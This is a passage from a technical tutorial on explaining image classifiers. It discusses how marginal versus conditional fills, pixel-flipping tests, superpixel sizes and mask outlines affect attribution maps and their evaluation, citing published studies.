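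For the water, the difference between the methods is 0.26, which is too large to be noise. Of the 40 marginal fills, 26 leave the probability at 0.95 and 14 lower it to 0.15, so the average drop is 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.06.

On this image, marginal resampling is therefore acceptable for finding the most important region but not for deciding whether the water matters. The conditional score doesn't show whether it does either, because the score would be low both if the classifier ignored the water and if the classifier relied on it but the sampler replaced it with more water.

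The developer needs to look at the individual fills. If the 14 harmful fills show cars and animals, and the harmless ones include grass and tarmac, the foreign objects caused the drop and her suspicion is probably wrong. If the harmful fills show all kinds of dry land and the harmless ones show water, the classifier relies on water, and the marginal map was the better guide.

She should also try a second sampler. If it also gives the water a score of about 0.04, the low conditional score doesn't depend on one inpainter. If it gives 0.20, the two samplers are filling the region differently, and she can't say how large the gap between the marginal and conditional scores is.

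To check whether marginal resampling is acceptable for the model in general, one needs to count how often marginal and conditional resampling lead to different answers across a random sample of photographs, because a single photograph can't show this.

### What the classifier still recognises

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposes a way to test a fill without computing any attribution map. The test replaces randomly chosen superpixels with the fill, in increasing numbers, and records the probability that the classifier still gives to the class it predicted for the intact image. The average of this probability over all amounts replaced is the fill's reliability score. A high score means that the classifier can still use what remains of the original image.

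Blücher and colleagues compared five fills on ImageNet photographs: the mean colour, pieces of random training images, a single colour drawn from the photograph, Telea's algorithm and a diffusion model. Filling with pieces of training images is marginal resampling. It scored low, which they attribute to the mismatch between the pieces and the rest of the image. Diffusion fills consistently scored highest.

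In a vision transformer, diffusion fills gave almost the same reliability scores as deleting the tokens of the missing patches, and similar internal activations. The two procedures have little in common, so their agreement is good evidence that diffusion fills disturb a transformer less than marginal patches do.

The check should include more than one superpixel size, because size changed the results. When the same share of the image was missing, the three simple fills (mean colour, training pieces and single colour) scored higher with a few large superpixels than with many small ones, because small superpixels scatter artificial edges over the whole image. Telea's algorithm and the diffusion model did better with small superpixels, because more of the pixels near each hole are still visible.

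Generators also have trouble filling very large holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to replace a photograph's highest-ranked patches with content from the classifier's second-choice class. It replaces at most half the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. It also leaves out classes that Stable Diffusion can't draw well. The same limit applies to anyone who wants conditional fills for unusual images.

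Whether marginal resampling is acceptable also depends on how the classifier was trained. Blücher and colleagues tested two networks with the same ResNet50 architecture. The standard version performed poorly with mean-colour fills. The other had been trained with much heavier augmentation (random changes to the training images) and confidently predicted the right class even when much of the image was covered, apparently because it had learned to ignore blank patches. A fill that looks unrealistic to a person may therefore be harmless for one model but not for another with the same architecture, so the check has to be repeated after retraining.

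Across all their experiments, the choice of fill changed the reliability score most. The number of superpixels and the model came next, and the shape of the superpixels mattered least.

Like Chang and colleagues' test with random pixels, the reliability score is higher for fills that restore the removed evidence, so a high score doesn't show that the fill is right. For example, when the two-pixel classifier's pixels agree 55 per cent of the time and we remove one, the inpainter that always makes them match leaves the originally predicted class with an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.504 for correct conditional fills and 0.50 for marginal fills. The inpainter therefore gets the best reliability score, although its removed-region score is wrong by 0.36 and the marginal one by only 0.04. The squared-error test doesn't have this flaw, because adding evidence that wasn't there increases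 the inpainter's error.

A low score doesn't prove that the fill is bad either, because the probability should fall if the removed superpixels contained the only evidence for the class.

### Can pixel flipping choose the better map?

When the marginal and conditional maps disagree, the usual test of which is more accurate is pixel flipping, which removes regions in the order of their scores. If a map is accurate, the class probability should fall quickly when the most influential regions are removed first, and slowly when the least influential are removed first. The deletion scores reported for several methods above come from removing the most influential regions first.

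Pixel flipping also needs a fill, and Blücher and colleagues show that its results depend heavily on which one is used. They combined the five fills with four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two versions of ResNet50, which makes 40 occlusion strategies. With each strategy, they ranked the same standard explanation methods on 100 random ImageNet images. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most influential regions first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first. A researcher could make almost any method look good by choosing a suitable strategy. With the least reliable fills, even a random ordering of the regions beat established methods.

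They then combined the two removal orders by subtracting one average probability from the other:

$$\text{combined score} = \text{average with least influential first} - \text{average with most influential first}.$$

A random map gets a combined score of zero with any fill, because both removal orders give the same average. Using the combined score reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. The rankings are therefore much more consistent, though they can still share the same error.

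It doesn't completely remove the influence of the fill. Blücher and colleagues divided images into 25 superpixels and computed Shapley values with several fills. When the flipped regions were replaced with pieces of training images, the maps made with such pieces scored 0.072 higher than the maps made with Telea's algorithm. When the flipped regions were filled with Telea's algorithm, the Telea maps scored 0.048 higher. Each fill favoured the maps made with it, so neither test can decide between marginal and conditional maps.

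These differences are modest, and the choice of fill mattered less than the choice between Shapley values and occluding one superpixel at a time. When Telea's algorithm filled the flipped regions, Shapley values scored between 0.40 and 0.47 depending on the fill used to compute them, while occlusion scored 0.33.

Blücher and colleagues also ran a test that removed the most influential regions first and replaced them with diffusion fills. Shapley values computed with marginal fills scored 0.22, the best published result, while those computed with the mean colour scored 0.20. Marginal fills can therefore rank large regions well even though the classifier handles the individual images badly.

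In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) found a much stronger preference for matching fills. Their method approximates the Shapley values of single pixels by replacing groups of pixels in random order and using the network's gradients. They tested it on ImageNet and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The replacement pixels come from one fixed image, such as a black or blurred one, so the study doesn't measure how well marginal resampling works, but it shows how unreliable a deletion test with a single fill can be.

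For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, they computed maps with five replacement images and tested each map with all five. Lower deletion scores are better.

| Fill used to make the map | Deletion score with black | Deletion score with white |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.011 | 0.183 |
| White | 0.172 | 0.011 |

The same map can look excellent or poor depending on the colour used in the test. For each of the five test images, the map made with that image scored best. Schut and colleagues suggest drawing replacements from a diffusion model, but leave this to future work.

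Anyone who still wants to use pixel flipping should test both maps with both fills and in both removal orders. If one map scores better in every combination, it probably ranks the regions better for this classifier. If each map scores better only with the fill used to compute it, the result shows only that the two methods remove different things.

### The shape of the hole

A fill can hide every pixel of an object and still reveal what the object was if the hole has the object's outline. To measure how much class information such outlines can carry, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, used several attribution methods to choose which pixels to remove from images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images marking the removed pixels. It reached almost 80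 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full photographs.

Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image. Rong and colleagues split the information that the filled image gives about the class into three parts:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x').$$

The first part is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once we know the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third, which is subtracted, is the information the mask would still add once we have seen the filled image. With a constant fill, we can recover the mask from the image, so the third part is zero and the result includes all the mask's information.

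A fill that blends in hides the mask better. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with twice as much weight on the four direct neighbours as on the diagonal ones. They solved these equations together to fill the whole hole, then added a little noise to make the fill harder to recognise. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most influential pixels first and once by removing the least influential first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.54 with the blended one.

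The blended fill also removed the need to retrain the classifier on filled images, which some researchers do to adapt it to them. The rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.86 and 0.95 for the two removal orders, and skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from about 100 minutes to 42 seconds.

The 80 per cent figure comes from a network trained on masks, and an ordinary classifier may make less use of them. Even so, Blücher and colleagues found that superpixels that follow the outlines of objects raised the reliability scores of all three simple fills, including marginal patches. Such superpixels may make marginal resampling seem less harmful than it is, because the classifier can recover some of the lost information from the shape of the filled region, as when a bird-shaped patch of gravel still looks like a bird.

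A region's outline also affects conditional samples. When we sample from $p(x_R \mid x_S)$, we assume that we chose the region without looking at its contents, but a superpixel's border depends on the pixels it encloses. Using square regions on a fixed grid for the check avoids both problems, even if the final maps use superpixels.
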